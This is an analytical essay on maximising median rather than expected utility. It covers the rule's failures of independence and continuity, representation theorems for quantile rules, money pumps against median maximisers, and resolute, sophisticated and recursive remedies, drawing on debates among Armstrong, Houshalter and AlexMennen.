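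Suppose a health charity has money for one programme. The first option saves ten people for certain. The second has a 40% chance of saving 10,000 and otherwise saves nine. Its median is nine, so a median maximiser with nothing else at stake chooses the first. It gives up a 40% chance of saving 9,990 more people to avoid a 60% chance of saving one fewer.

In *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter defended the rule on the grounds that it won't sacrifice most of one's possible worlds to very unlikely ones. But the risk here has a 40% chance, which isn't very unlikely. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Houshalter also imagined a "utility competition" in which agents with different rules face the same situations, and expected the median maximiser to win usually. In this case it does beat the expected-utility maximiser 60% of the time, by one life, but it loses the other 40% of the time by 9,990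 lives.

Background uncertainty also makes the rule give some value to a less-than-even chance of a gain, within the same limits as before. The homeowner with a standard deviation of £100,000 would pay about £13,900 for a 10% chance of gaining £300,000, the same amount they would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing it. A 40% chance of a gain is worth at most £96,700 to them, even if the gain is £10 million and its expected value £4 million. Somebody for whom money has sharply diminishing value might also sell that chance for a modest sum, because the ten-millionth pound does little for them. The median maximiser would sell it for just as little even if they valued the prize enormously.

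### Adding imagined decisions

In *Median utility rather than mean?*, Armstrong suggested adding hypothetical choices to the real ones to deal with rare events that the agent considers especially bad or good. He said there might be better ways to do this.

Armstrong gave a fuller defence to AlexMennen. He argued that people know a chocolate cake is worth 10 units of utility to them and a coffee 2 because they have chosen, or imagined choosing, between a coffee and a 20% chance of a cake. If past experience and imagination may help to construct a utility function, a median maximiser should be allowed to use them too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks it cheating to count decisions that will never occur, since the usual method of fixing utilities relies on many such decisions.

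It isn't clear that the repair gives the right answers. Suppose a homeowner with no other uncertainty imagines owning seven houses, each with an independent 10% risk of a £300,000 fire. Six uninsured houses have a 53% chance of all escaping fire, but seven have only a 48% chance. The median maximiser therefore insures one house and leaves the other six uninsured, and the rule doesn't determine whether the real house is the insured one. Imagining more houses doesn't help, because at any premium above £30,000 the homeowner will insure fewer than ten of them, even if there are thousands. As long as the results add up in pounds, imagined decisions only push the agent towards maximising average pounds.

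The agent would insure a house at a realistic premium only if it added up the results using a cardinal utility function that makes a large loss more than proportionally bad. A ranking of single outcomes from best to worst isn't enough, because it doesn't determine how an imagined fire and a real pay rise combine.

AlexMennen asked whether Armstrong meant that the agent should average its utility over many hypothetical scenarios and then take the median of the averages. Armstrong said that he was counting all the decisions one can imagine making as well as those one expects to make, which should bring the median and the mean closer together. AlexMennen then pointed out that if the repaired rule behaves almost like expected utility, it is hard to find problems that it gets wrong, but equally hard to claim any advantage for it. Given an unbounded utility function, an agent following it might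 even pay Pascal's mugger.

Armstrong's post describes the median rule as a "clunky version" of expected utility for choices that come up often, and says the point of the rule is how it handles rare ones. But imagined repetitions turn rare situations into frequent ones. An agent that imagines enough independent fires will take fires seriously, and one that imagines enough independent muggings will pay the mugger. To get the answers Armstrong wants, somebody has to include the fires and exclude the muggings, and the median rule gives no basis for that choice.

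## Which axioms of rational preference the rule keeps and breaks

Decision theorists test decision rules against general conditions on preference, especially the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The median rule satisfies completeness and transitivity but violates independence and continuity, though it almost satisfies a weaker form of continuity.

### One score for each option

Any rule that scores each option with a single number is complete and transitive. The median rule always gives such a number because, as Manski notes, every probability distribution has a finite quantile at any level strictly between 0 and 1. When an option has several medians, the rule uses the lowest, so it values a fair coin toss between 0 and 10 at 0 and ranks it below a certain 5. An agent who kept the whole range of medians, here 0 to 10, would have no obvious way to compare the two.

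An option's median doesn't depend on which other options are available, so adding an option never changes how a median maximiser ranks the others. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and it is easy to confuse with the independence axiom. V_V, a commenter in the 2015 LessWrong debate, confused the two when describing a diner who chooses ice cream over cake, then switches to cake on hearing that there is also fruit. A median maximiser wouldn't switch, because adding fruit doesn't change the median of ice cream or cake.

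Another commenter answered with a diner who breaks the independence axiom. This diner also picks ice cream over cake, but switches to cake when the waiter says there is a 50% chance the kitchen has run out of both. The switch breaks the axiom because the added chance of getting neither dessert is the same for both orders.

### The independence reversal

A median maximiser can violate the independence axiom by reversing its preference between two options when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. Suppose A pays 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, while B pays 5 for certain. The maximiser prefers A, because A's median is 10 and B's is 5. Now mix each option with a 45% chance of getting nothing. A then pays 10 with probability 0.33, so its median falls to 0. B pays 5 with probability 0.55, so its median is still 5, and the maximiser prefers B.

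| | Chance of 10 | Chance of 5 | Chance of 0 | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 40% | 10 | 6 |
| B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| A, after mixing | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0 | 3.3 |
| B, after mixing | 0% | 55% | 45% | 5 | 2.75 |

The median maximiser prefers A to B, but after the mixing it prefers B. The averages keep their order because mixing multiplies both of them by 0.55. Medians don't scale this way. Manski remarks that quantiles "do not iterate", so one can't work out the median of a compound lottery from the medians of its parts. Replacing A with its median of 10 inside the mixture would give a 55% chance of 10, which has a median of 10, whereas the mixture's true median is 0.

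The formula for adding a disaster, (0.5 − *e*)/(1 − *e*), explains the switch. With *e* = 0.45 it gives 1/11, so an agent comparing the two mixtures is comparing the 9% quantiles of A and B, which are 0 and 5. Adding a chance of something bad makes the agent more cautious about everything else, while adding a chance of something good makes it bolder. For example, a median maximiser prefers a certain 5 to a 20% chance of 100. But if there is a 45% chance that it will receive 1,000 instead of whichever option it chose, it prefers the 20% chance of 100, because the median of that mixture is 100.

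Suppose a woman has a 45% chance of dying this year whichever of two jobs she takes, and ranks death below any job. If she maximises median utility, she will compare the jobs by how they turn out when they go almost as badly as they can. If her chance of dying rises to 51%, she becomes indifferent between all jobs, because her median outcome is death whichever she takes. The usual argument for independence is that she should set her risk of dying aside, because the job makes no difference if she dies, and if she lives, she faces the same choice as a healthy person.

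Armstrong argued that an agent who makes a single choice of policy doesn't need independence. V_V replied that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is already about single choices. Both claims have some merit. Displaying the reversal takes two choices, so someone who only ever chooses between A and B will never display it. But independence is a condition on preferences, including preferences about choices that never come up, and the woman's preference between the jobs depends on an illness that neither job affects. That is a reason to doubt her preference even if nobody could exploit it over a series of decisions.

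### Two forms of continuity

The theorem's continuity condition requires some mixture of 10 and 0 to be exactly as good as a certain 5. No mixture meets this requirement under the median rule, because the median is 10 when the chance of 10 is above one half and 0 otherwise. Rostek similarly observes that, for a quantile maximiser, the certain payoff equal in value to a lottery is always one of the lottery's own outcomes. Every mixture of 10 and 0 is therefore exactly as good as a certain 10 or a certain 0, and no other certain payoff has an equivalent mixture.

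The weaker *Archimedean* form requires only that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A with a small enough chance of C is still better than B, and C with a small enough chance of A is still worse than B. The median rule satisfies this for payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, since a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 0 has a median of 10, which is better than 5, while reversing the chances gives a median of 0, which is worse.

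The continuity axiom says that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then mixing a small enough chance of A into C gives a lottery worse than B, and mixing a small enough chance of C into A gives one better than B. Median maximisation can break this axiom only when a lottery's probability splits at exactly one half. Let A be a certain 10, B a certain 5, and C a fair coin toss between 0 and 10. If the rule uses the lowest median, C has a median of 0 and loses to B. But if A replaces C one time in a trillion, the chance of 0 falls just below one half, the median jumps to 10, and the mixture beats B. The same happens however small the chance of A is. In general, this failure requires C to have exactly half its probability at or below its median and none between its median and B's. If the rule uses the highest median instead, the second part of the axiom can fail, because A can have a similar gap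 between its median and B's.

The rule keeps the Archimedean condition, but this counts only slightly in its favour. Theorists adopt the condition partly to exclude agents who would refuse any gain that carried the slightest chance of disaster. A median maximiser is close to the opposite extreme, because it ignores how bad the outcomes below the median are.

### Dominance and its repair

Far more people accept stochastic dominance than independence. In its weak version, if A is at least as likely as B to exceed any given level, the agent should rank A at least as high as B. Manski calls this perhaps the most basic criterion of reasonableness. The median rule satisfies it because B has a better than even chance of exceeding any level below its own median, so A does too, and A's median can't be lower than B's.

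Maximising median utility violates strict stochastic dominance. A 99% chance of 10 (and otherwise 0) dominates a 60% chance of 10, but both have a median of 10, so the agent is indifferent between them. Manski proves that when one option dominates another, its median is higher only if it has a better than even chance of beating the other's median. An option can be more likely than another to exceed every level below the top prize and still have the same median. Manski concludes that the rule treats too many different options as equally good.

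His repair is *lexicographic*. The agent compares medians first, and if they tie it compares a second quantile, then a third, and so on. Suppose the sequence after the median is the 0.25-quantile, the 0.75-quantile, the odd eighths, the odd sixteenths and so on. Any two different distributions differ at one of these levels, so no two tie, and an option that strictly dominates another always ranks above it. The refined rule is still ordinal, but it now ranks the 99% chance higher at the second step, because its 0.25-quantile is 10 and the other option's is 0.

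The agent must choose the order in which to compare quantiles, though, and that order can determine which option they take. Compare a certain 10 with a lottery that pays 0 with probability 0.3, 10 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.3. Both have a median of 10. An agent who compares the 0.25-quantiles next takes the certain 10, while one who compares the 0.75-quantiles next takes the lottery.

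The repair also removes some of the continuity that the plain rule had. If two bell-shaped prospects have the same median, an agent who breaks ties in the median by the 0.25-quantile prefers the narrower one. But mixing any chance, however small, of something with a higher median into the wider prospect raises its median slightly, and the agent then prefers it. The Archimedean condition now fails for ordinary distributions as well as for those with a split at one half.

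### Why an ordinal rule has to use a quantile

The axioms so far have mostly counted against the rule. The first argument for it is a theorem, published by the economist Christopher Chambers in 2009, that any rule which uses only the order of the outcomes and respects weak dominance is essentially a quantile rule. Rostek describes the theorem as a compelling motivation for studying quantile rules.

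Fadina, Liu and Wang, in *One axiom to rule them all* (2022), state the result as three conditions on the number that a rule assigns to a distribution. The number must respect weak dominance. It must satisfy a technical continuity condition, which selects the lowest quantile where there is a choice. And it must be *ordinal* in a strong sense: if we re-score every outcome with a continuous function that keeps their order, the number must change by the same function. (The target rule doesn't qualify, because re-scoring the outcomes can carry them across a target that stays where it is.)

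Part of Fadina and colleagues' proof of their own theorem shows why only quantiles meet its conditions. Suppose an ordinal rule assigns the value 5 to a lottery that pays either 0 or 10. If we re-score each outcome *x* between 0 and 10 as *x*²/10, then 0 and 10 stay the same, so the lottery is unchanged and its value must still be 5. But the re-scoring turns 5 into 2.5, so an ordinal rule must also assign the lottery the value 2.5. Any value strictly between 0 and 10 leads to the same contradiction, so the value must be 0 or 10. In the same way, no ordinal rule can place a lottery's value strictly inside a gap between its outcomes.

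Next, let *p* be the value the rule gives to a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Any bounded prospect whose range has no gaps is a re-scoring of this draw, in which each number becomes the prospect's quantile at that level. For example, a draw of 0.3 becomes the 0.3-quantile. By ordinality, the rule must value the prospect at its *p*-quantile. So *p* alone fixes the rule for all such prospects, and the rest of the proof extends this to lumpy and unbounded ones.

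Chambers allowed only re-scorings that give different outcomes different scores. Fadina and colleagues also allow continuous re-scorings with flat stretches, which give some neighbouring outcomes the same score. Only quantiles satisfy this slightly stronger axiom, so Fadina and colleagues need no other, and respect for weak dominance follows from it. No rule satisfies an axiom that allows every order-preserving re-scoring. Suppose a re-scoring jumps at the value the rule gives a continuous prospect. The score at that point could be on the lower or upper side of the jump. The prospect hits that exact point with probability zero, so both versions produce the same lottery, yet the rule would have to give that lottery two different values. The axiom can allow jumps if the point of the jump always goes to the same side. Only the lowest quantiles satisfy it if that side is the lower one, and only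 the highest if it is the upper one.

They also prove a version for preferences, which assumes that every prospect is exactly as good as some certain payoff. If re-scoring never changes the agent's ranking of prospects, the agent ranks them by a constant times a quantile. The constant can be zero or negative, so ordinality alone doesn't guarantee that an agent prefers more to less. It also allows an agent who is indifferent to everything and one who *minimises* a quantile.

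### Rostek's five axioms

These theorems take the probabilities as given. Rostek follows the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived an agent's probabilities and utilities together from preferences alone. An option in this framework assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Rostek places five conditions on preferences between such options:

- Ordering: the preferences are complete and transitive.
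- Pivotal Monotonicity: only the outcome on an option's pivotal event matters, as long as no other outcome crosses it.
- Comparative Probability: if the agent would rather have the better of two prizes on event E and the worse on event F than the other way round, then changing what happens on all other events never strictly reverses this.
- Non-Degeneracy: the agent isn't indifferent among all options.
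- Event Continuity: roughly, one can divide the possible states into pieces so small that no single piece overturns a strict preference between simple bets.

Rostek keeps Savage's numbering but omits the second axiom, the sure-thing principle, which serves as the independence axiom in Savage's system.

Suppose a couple planning an outdoor wedding expects a disaster if there is a storm (20% likely), a damp party if it drizzles (25%), a pleasant one if it is cloudy (30%) and a perfect one if it is sunny (25%). If they maximise median utility, cloud is the pivotal event, because the probabilities, added up from the worst outcome, pass one half there. Their valuation of the plan stays the same if a stronger tent turns the disaster into a damp party, or if sunshine brings only a pleasant party, but it changes if cloud brings a better or worse party. If they maximised the 0.1-quantile instead,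 the storm would be pivotal, and if they maximised the 0.9-quantile, sunshine would be.

Rostek proves that an agent satisfies the five axioms exactly when it maximises some quantile, and that the agent's preferences determine which one. The proof assumes that numbers can represent the ranking of outcomes. The utilities are only ordinal. If the quantile is strictly between 0 and 1, the preferences also determine a single set of probabilities.

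Inferring the agent's probabilities from its preferences was the hard part. Savage's method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is to ask which event the agent would rather bet on. A median maximiser who thinks E has a 30% chance and F a 20% chance is indifferent between the two bets, because both will probably lose and so have the same median. The method can therefore sort events into only two groups, those the agent treats as impossible and those it treats as certain.

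Rostek solves this by adding a third event, G, that overlaps with neither E nor F. If G has a 25% chance, a bet on "E or G" wins with probability 55% and a bet on "F or G" with probability 45%. The agent strictly prefers the first bet, which shows that it thinks E is more likely than F. By varying G, an observer can compare any two events that are small enough, and can use the probabilities of small events to work out those of larger ones.

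An agent that maximises the worst possible outcome (a quantile of 0) or the best (a quantile of 1) doesn't reveal probabilities in this way. It is indifferent to swapping outcomes between any two events it considers possible, however unequal their chances. For quantiles in between, the Comparative Probability axiom makes the agent's probabilities add up. Without that axiom, the agent still maximises a quantile, but it might give "E or F" a different weight from the sum of its weights for E and F.

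Rostek shows that median maximisers have probabilistic beliefs as precise as those of an expected-utility maximiser. This answers a suspicion that they don't really use probabilities, which arises because they violate most of the axioms in two well-known accounts of probabilistic belief, one by Machina and Schmeidler and the other by Grant.

### The quantile as an attitude to risk

Rostek's theorem leaves one free number, the quantile, which both Rostek and Manski interpret as the agent's attitude to risk. Manski defines gamble A as riskier than gamble B if there is some level x such that A is at least as likely as B to yield y or less for every y below x, and at least as likely as B to yield more than y for every y above x. By this definition, any gamble is riskier than any certain payoff. Manski proved that if a quantile maximiser accepts the riskier of two gambles, so does everyone who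 maximises a higher quantile, apart from possible ties.

For example, the five-outcome lottery, whose median is 20, has a 65% chance of paying 20 or less. Everyone whose quantile is 0.65 or lower therefore prefers a guaranteed 30, and everyone with a higher quantile prefers the lottery. Rostek describes the difference as one of *downside risk*. An agent with a low quantile guards against losses more often and takes chances on gains less often.

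This way of measuring caution is simpler than the one in expected utility theory, where one person can be more cautious than another when both are poor and less cautious when both are rich. Quantile maximisers can always be ranked from most to least cautious, whatever their wealth or the size of the gamble. Manski points out that the comparison works even for two people who disagree about which outcomes are better. However, one number can't describe someone who gambles with pocket money but won't risk their house.

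### Taking the better of two prospects

Suppose one of 100 tickets is drawn at random to decide what two prospects pay. The first pays 0 on tickets 1 to 60 and 100 on the rest. The second pays 30 on every ticket. Both pay at least as much on higher tickets as on lower ones. A third prospect pays the better of the two payoffs on each ticket, which is 30 on tickets 1 to 60 and 100 on the rest. The medians of the first two prospects are 0 and 30, and the median of the third is 30, the higher of the two. The averages of the first two are 40 and 30, but the average of the third is 58, which is higher than either.

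A rule is *max-stable* if it always values the better-of-each combination of two gambles at the higher of their two values, and *min-stable* if it always values the worse-of-each combination at the lower. Chambers, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance*, identify the rules that have both properties, given a continuity condition and the requirement that different certain payoffs get different values. Their motivation is financial. Suppose a regulator is judging two losses that rise and fall together. If both are acceptable, max and min-stability imply that taking the larger loss in each outcome is also acceptable. If neither is acceptable, taking the smaller loss in each outcome is also unacceptable.

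In the family of rules called *Λ-quantiles*, the probability level may vary with the outcome. Apart from a re-scoring, such a rule values a prospect at the highest outcome *x* for which the chance of getting *x* or less is below Λ(*x*), where Λ never increases with *x*. If Λ is one half everywhere, the rule gives the median.

Suppose instead that Λ is one half for levels below 100 and one tenth from 100 upwards, so the agent wants much more assurance about large sums. It values a 60% chance of 200, with 50 otherwise, at 100, so it prefers a certain 150. A median maximiser would take the gamble. If all the payoffs are divided by ten, both agents gamble. This agent looks more like a sensible person than a median maximiser does, but its rule isn't ordinal, because it has to decide that caution begins at 100.

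Max-stability is also an odd requirement for a rule for personal choice. The combination gives the agent the second prospect's guaranteed 30 and the first one's 40% chance of 100, but a median maximiser considers it no better than the 30 alone.

### Why one half?

Chambers's and Rostek's theorems allow every quantile and give no reason to favour the median over the 0.4-quantile or the 0.9-quantile. Manski thought it might sometimes be useful to call the median "risk-neutral" but saw no compelling theoretical reason to do so.

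Fadina and colleagues do have a result that singles out the median. It also requires the rule to respect re-scorings that reverse the scale, such as counting lives lost instead of lives saved. The 0.1-quantile of lives saved corresponds to the 0.9-quantile of lives lost, so a rule that uses the 0.1-quantile on both scales gives conflicting answers. For distributions without gaps, only the median gives the same answer on both scales. Where there is a gap at one half, reversing the scale swaps the lowest and highest medians, so neither meets the requirement. A rule that gives an interval instead of a single number can still meet it by treating the two ends alike, as the interval from the 0.25-quantile to the 0.75-quantile does. The interval of medians is the smallest one that meets it.

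Symmetry is a natural requirement for a statistician summarising measurements, because the typical train journey shouldn't depend on whether they record minutes early or minutes late. An agent choosing between prospects has less reason to accept it, because better and worse outcomes aren't interchangeable. An agent that wants to guard against bad results more carefully than it pursues good ones can express this by maximising a quantile below one half. The average also satisfies symmetry, so symmetry favours the median only for someone who already accepts ordinality.

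The theorems show that the median rule reflects a coherent preference and is not just a trick for avoiding Pascal's mugger. A median maximiser has a complete and transitive ranking, definite probabilities and a stable attitude to risk. But such a theorem shows only that preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when they follow a certain rule. The same is true of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Nobody can consistently accept both sets of axioms, because an ordinal rule that respects dominance is a quantile rule, and quantile rules break independence.

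The choice between median and expected utility depends largely on how attractive ordinality is. Rostek suggests that it could suit an agent who wants a decision that doesn't depend on uncertain judgements about how much better one outcome is than another, or an adviser who needs a rule for many people who agree only that more is better. For some outcomes, such as careers or letter grades, a ranking may be all that is available.

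Even then, the ranking of outcomes alone doesn't justify the median rule's choice. Suppose A gives a 60% chance of 10 and otherwise 0, while B gives 5 for certain. Neither option dominates. If 5 pays for an operation and 10 pays for the operation and a holiday, most people would want B. If 5 is useless and 10 pays for the operation, they would want A. A median maximiser takes A in both cases because the ranking of 0, 5 and 10 is the same, but A isn't necessarily a good choice for all utilities with that ranking. Somebody who knew only the ranking could decline to compare A with B, but the completeness axiom requires a comparison. Under ordinality, the agent can then only compare them by a quantile, which it has to pick for some reason other than the ranking.

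## Whether a median maximiser can act consistently over time

The median rule's preference reversal does no harm when the two choices are unrelated. In the earlier example, A pays 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, while B pays 5 for certain. The agent prefers A, but prefers B once each is mixed with a 45% chance of nothing. Now suppose the 45% chance is resolved first. If it occurs, the game ends with a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the agent chooses between A and B.

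Before the draw, the agent compares whole plans. The plan for A has a median of 0 and the plan for B has a median of 5, so it plans to take B. But if the game continues, the 45% risk has passed and the agent prefers A. Its tastes haven't changed, and it has learned only that the game didn't end, a possibility it had already allowed for when planning.

### Paying twice to stand still

A dealer who knows the agent's preferences can profit from this. Suppose the agent starts with A, which it will receive if the game continues.

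1. Before the draw, the dealer offers B in exchange for A and a fee of 1. Keeping A has a median of 0. Swapping gives 4 with probability 0.55 and −1 otherwise, for a median of 4, so the agent swaps.
2. The machine makes its draw. If the game ends, the agent has lost 1.
3. If the game continues, the dealer offers A back in exchange for B and another fee of 1. Keeping B leaves the agent with 4 for certain. Swapping gives 8 with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise, for a median of 8, so the agent swaps again.

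| What happens | Probability | Result of keeping A | Result after the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game ends at the draw | 45% | 0 | −1 |
| The game continues and A pays | 33% | 10 | 8 |
| The game continues and A doesn't pay | 22% | 0 | −2 |

The agent is worse off in every case than if it had ignored the dealer. Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a *money pump*. The dealer could have charged much more, since the agent would pay anything under 5 for each swap.

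The money pump works on an agent that judges each offer separately, without considering its later choices. A less naive agent can avoid it, but every way of doing so changes what the median rule recommends.

### Choosing one policy and keeping to it

Armstrong's remedy in *Median utility rather than mean?* is a single "ultra-choice". The agent works out the median result of every policy it could follow and picks the policy with the best median. From then on it only carries out that policy. Houshalter proposed much the same thing in the comments. He wrote that expected utility has no memory and needs none, because it is consistent at every point in time. An agent that can bind itself in advance doesn't need a rule with that property.

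Philosophers call this *resolute choice*. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, Edward McClennen developed the theory in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent evaluates the whole decision tree before any uncertainty is resolved, then follows the best plan without re-evaluating it.

This does stop the pump. Keeping A has a median of 0, swapping once and then keeping B has a median of 4, and swapping twice has a median of −1. The agent therefore pays for the first swap and refuses the second.

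When it refuses A, though, it turns down a median of 8 for a certain 4, and it can explain this only by mentioning the draw. If the chance of the game ending at the draw had been below one in six, the best plan would have been to take A. Two agents with the same money, options and beliefs about the future can therefore choose differently because one of them survived a greater risk earlier. For example, a woman who has just survived an operation with a 45% death rate would have to be more cautious in choosing her next job than a woman whose operation was safe.

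The agent also needs a date on which to make its ultra-choice. It will take B if it adopts the rule before the draw and A if it adopts it afterwards. Somebody who takes up median maximisation at forty has to choose between the policy that looks best at forty and the one that would have looked best at birth. The rule can't settle this, because one has to pick a starting point before comparing medians.

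Armstrong told AlexMennen that money pumps were "(almost)" no longer an issue for such an agent, because a policy that allows them is almost certainly inferior to one that doesn't. A policy that loses something in every case does have a lower median, but one that loses only in the worse half of cases may not. Suppose the dealer gives the agent a penny for a promise to hand over 100 if the game ends at the draw. The median of the plan to take B rises from 5 to 5.01, so the agent promises. The agent gains a penny 55% of the time, so this isn't a money pump, but it is a terrible bargain, and choosing a policy in advance doesn't prevent it.

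### Paying for a distribution that was free

AlexMennen doubted that choosing policies removed the reason for accepting independence, and offered a case in which the agent makes only one decision in any possible world. In scenario X, the agent chooses between A and B and gets its choice. In scenario Y, it chooses between A and B but may get a third outcome, C, instead. An agent that violates independence may pay to choose A in X and B in Y. If the two scenarios have suitable probabilities, it could have had the same overall chances of A, B and C without paying, by choosing B in X and A in Y.

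AlexMennen's version gives C a 50% chance and makes Y twice as likely as X. To fit it to the median rule, we can let A and B be the options above, give C a payoff of 0 and a one-third chance, and give X a 40% chance and Y a 60% chance.

| | Scenario X (40%) | Scenario Y (60%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent pays for | A | B, or 0 one time in three | 40% A, 40% B, 20% nothing |
| What it could have free | B | A, or 0 one time in three | 40% A, 40% B, 20% nothing |

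In scenario X, the agent prefers A, which has a median of 10. In scenario Y, it prefers B, which gives a two-thirds chance of 5 and a median of 5, over A, which gives a 40% chance of 10 and a median of 0. The agent will therefore pay a small fee in either scenario and gain nothing from it.

Houshalter replied that AlexMennen had missed the point, because an agent that chooses its policy once always makes the same decision given the same information, and so can't be inconsistent. AlexMennen answered that an agent can also be inconsistent between possible worlds, for example by paying for something it could have had free. Armstrong granted that independence had a philosophical motive as well as the practical one of avoiding money pumps, but thought the practical one much more important. He added that people don't have utility functions and will have to construct them, and that the result will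 almost certainly depend on which situations they happen to meet.

AlexMennen rejected this, objecting that if preferences between outcomes change with the options on offer, it is hard to see how they are preferences between outcomes at all, rather than tendencies to make certain choices. Armstrong answered that once an agent has fixed a median-maximising policy, there is almost certainly some utility function whose expectation the policy maximises, so the agent obeys independence from then on. In the game above, assigning utilities of 0, 7 and 10 to payoffs of 0, 5 and 10 makes B better than A, with expected utilities of 7 and 6. But if the risk at the draw had been 5% instead of 45%, the policy would have been to take A, and those utilities would be wrong. The utility function here is derived from the policy, so the agent can't use it to choose a policy.

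Whether the objection holds depends on when the agent chooses. If it waits until it knows which scenario it is in, AlexMennen is right. If it chooses beforehand, the free policy has a median of 5 and the one with the fees has a median of 5 minus a fee, so it takes the free one. AlexMennen asked whether Armstrong had meant that the agent should pick its policy using its prior probabilities, without updating them on what it has observed, "like UDT but with medians". UDT is updateless decision theory, which originated on LessWrong and has an agent follow the policy that looks best before it has observed anything. Armstrong said yes, and apologised for being unclear.

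A median maximiser can therefore avoid the problem in AlexMennen's case, but choosing one policy for the rest of its life isn't enough, because its plan must also cover scenarios that it already knows to be false.

### Planning around one's later choices

An agent that cannot bind itself in this way, or sees no reason to honour a plan it no longer likes, can still predict what it will do. In *sophisticated choice*, the agent first works out what it will want at the last decision, then makes its earlier decisions with this in mind.

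A sophisticated median maximiser refuses the dealer's first offer because it foresees that it would accept the second too, and the two swaps together have a median of −1, while keeping A has a median of 0. But the dealer can still sell it a commitment. Suppose that the agent can choose between A and B if the game continues, and that for a fee of 1 the dealer will lock it into B beforehand. The agent knows that it will choose A if it is left free, so staying free has a median of 0. Being locked in gives it 4 or −1, with a median of 4, so it pays the fee. Staying free and then choosing B would have given it 5 or 0, which is better by 1 in every case.

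*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) gives a general version of this trap, for any agent whose preferences reverse in this way. The original version of *On The Independence Axiom* treated sophisticated agents as immune to money pumps. Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that, on the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if it knows in advance which decisions it will face and still pays for something it could have kept for free. The post's author agreed and added a correction.

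People do pay to restrict their own later choices. A saver who expects to be tempted may put money in an account that charges for early withdrawals, but she regards the temptation as a mistake, or at least as a change in what she wants. The median maximiser follows the same rule before and after the draw, and has no reason to think that either judgement is mistaken.

A median maximiser will also reject free information, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the worries about theories that drop independence. Suppose the machine has already made its draw, and the agent must choose between A and B without knowing the result. The agent chooses B, for a median of 5. If somebody offers to tell it the result first, it foresees that it will choose A if it hears that the game continues, which would lower its median to 0. It would give up almost 5 to avoid being told, although it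 could hear the result and choose B anyway.

### Taking medians of medians

Economists who study decisions over many periods often evaluate plans *recursively*. They assign a value to each possible situation at the last stage, use those values to work out the value of each situation at the stage before, and so on back to the present. With averages, this gives the same answer as averaging over all the final outcomes at once, by the law of iterated expectations. No such law holds for quantiles such as the median, so the two methods can give different answers.

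De Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, use this difference to show that an agent who maximises a quantile of its total future utility can be inconsistent. One prospect can have a lower quantile than another today, even though its quantile will be at least as high whatever the agent learns tomorrow. In the game with the draw, for example, the plans for A and B are equally good if the game ends, and the plan for A is better if it continues, but the plan for B has the higher median beforehand.

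De Castro and Galvao therefore define the agent's preferences recursively. A plan's value is the current period's utility plus a discounted quantile of the plan's value in the next period. They prove that these preferences are dynamically consistent, meaning that if two plans are the same until the next period, and one is at least as good as the other whatever the agent learns then, it is also at least as good now. Choosing the best action each period also gives the same value as choosing the best complete plan at the start. They conclude that nobody can use a money pump against such an agent.

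In the game with the draw, the recursive agent replaces A with its median, and so values the plan for A at 10 and the plan for B at 5. It plans to take A and does so, without needing to bind itself or remember the draw. But the plan for A pays 0 two times in three, so its overall median is 0. The agent values it at 10 because it takes a median of medians, which can differ from the median of all the plan's payoffs.

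With more stages, the difference can become absurd. Suppose an agent wins a prize of 10 only if it passes ten stages, each with a probability of 0.55, and it learns the result of each stage before the next begins. At the last stage, the agent is more likely than not to win, so reaching that stage is worth 10. Reaching the ninth stage is then also worth 10, and so on back to the first. The recursive agent therefore values the whole contest at 10, although it has only about a 0.25% chance of winning. It can also make the opposite mistake. If the agent needs to succeed at only one of ten attempts, each with a probability of 0.45, it has about a 99.75% chance of winning, but it values the contest at 0.

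Recursive evaluation also undoes most of Armstrong's defence of the rule, which relied on many small risks adding up. A median maximiser that chooses a policy for a hundred of Armstrong's £0.20 tickets, each with a 30% chance of paying £1, buys 99. A recursive agent that hears the result of each ticket before buying the next buys none, because each ticket will probably lose. A recursive agent with no other uncertainty that faces a one-in-a-million risk of death on each car journey will never wear a seat belt, even if it has ten million journeys to make and is almost certain to die on one of them.

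These values depend on when the agent learns the results, so it may be willing to pay to change the timing. Suppose it already has a ticket for the ten-stage contest, and the results are settled and will be announced all together. Its median payoff is 0. For a fee of 9, the organisers will instead read the results out one at a time. The agent would then value its position at 10 − 9 = 1, so it pays, and whatever the results, it ends up 9 worse off than if it had heard them all together. This doesn't contradict de Castro and Galvao's theorem, which holds the order of events fixed. But the protection against money pumps doesn't extend to cases where the agent, or somebody trading with it, can change that order.

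The recursive model has another drawback for somebody who chose the median because it needs only a ranking of outcomes. To compare plans that span several periods, the agent adds up utilities, and the sum depends on their size. De Castro and Galvao recognise that this may seem at odds with an ordinal rule. They derive the sum from other conditions, chiefly that a plan must be at least as good as another if it gives at least as good a stream of consumption in every possible state of the world. Their agent's attitude to risk still depends only on the quantile, while the shape of its utility function determines how willing it is to move consumption from one period to another. Economists often want to separate these two attitudes, and expected utility can't do so.

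### Does rationality require independence?

The median rule is one of many decision rules that drop independence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls inconsistency over time the most widely discussed worry about them. Peter Hammond published the standard argument in 1988. *On The Independence Axiom* presents it as showing that an agent must satisfy independence if it has two properties. The first is *dynamic consistency*, which means that the agent carries out the plans it makes. The second, called *consequentialism* in this debate, means that its choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there.

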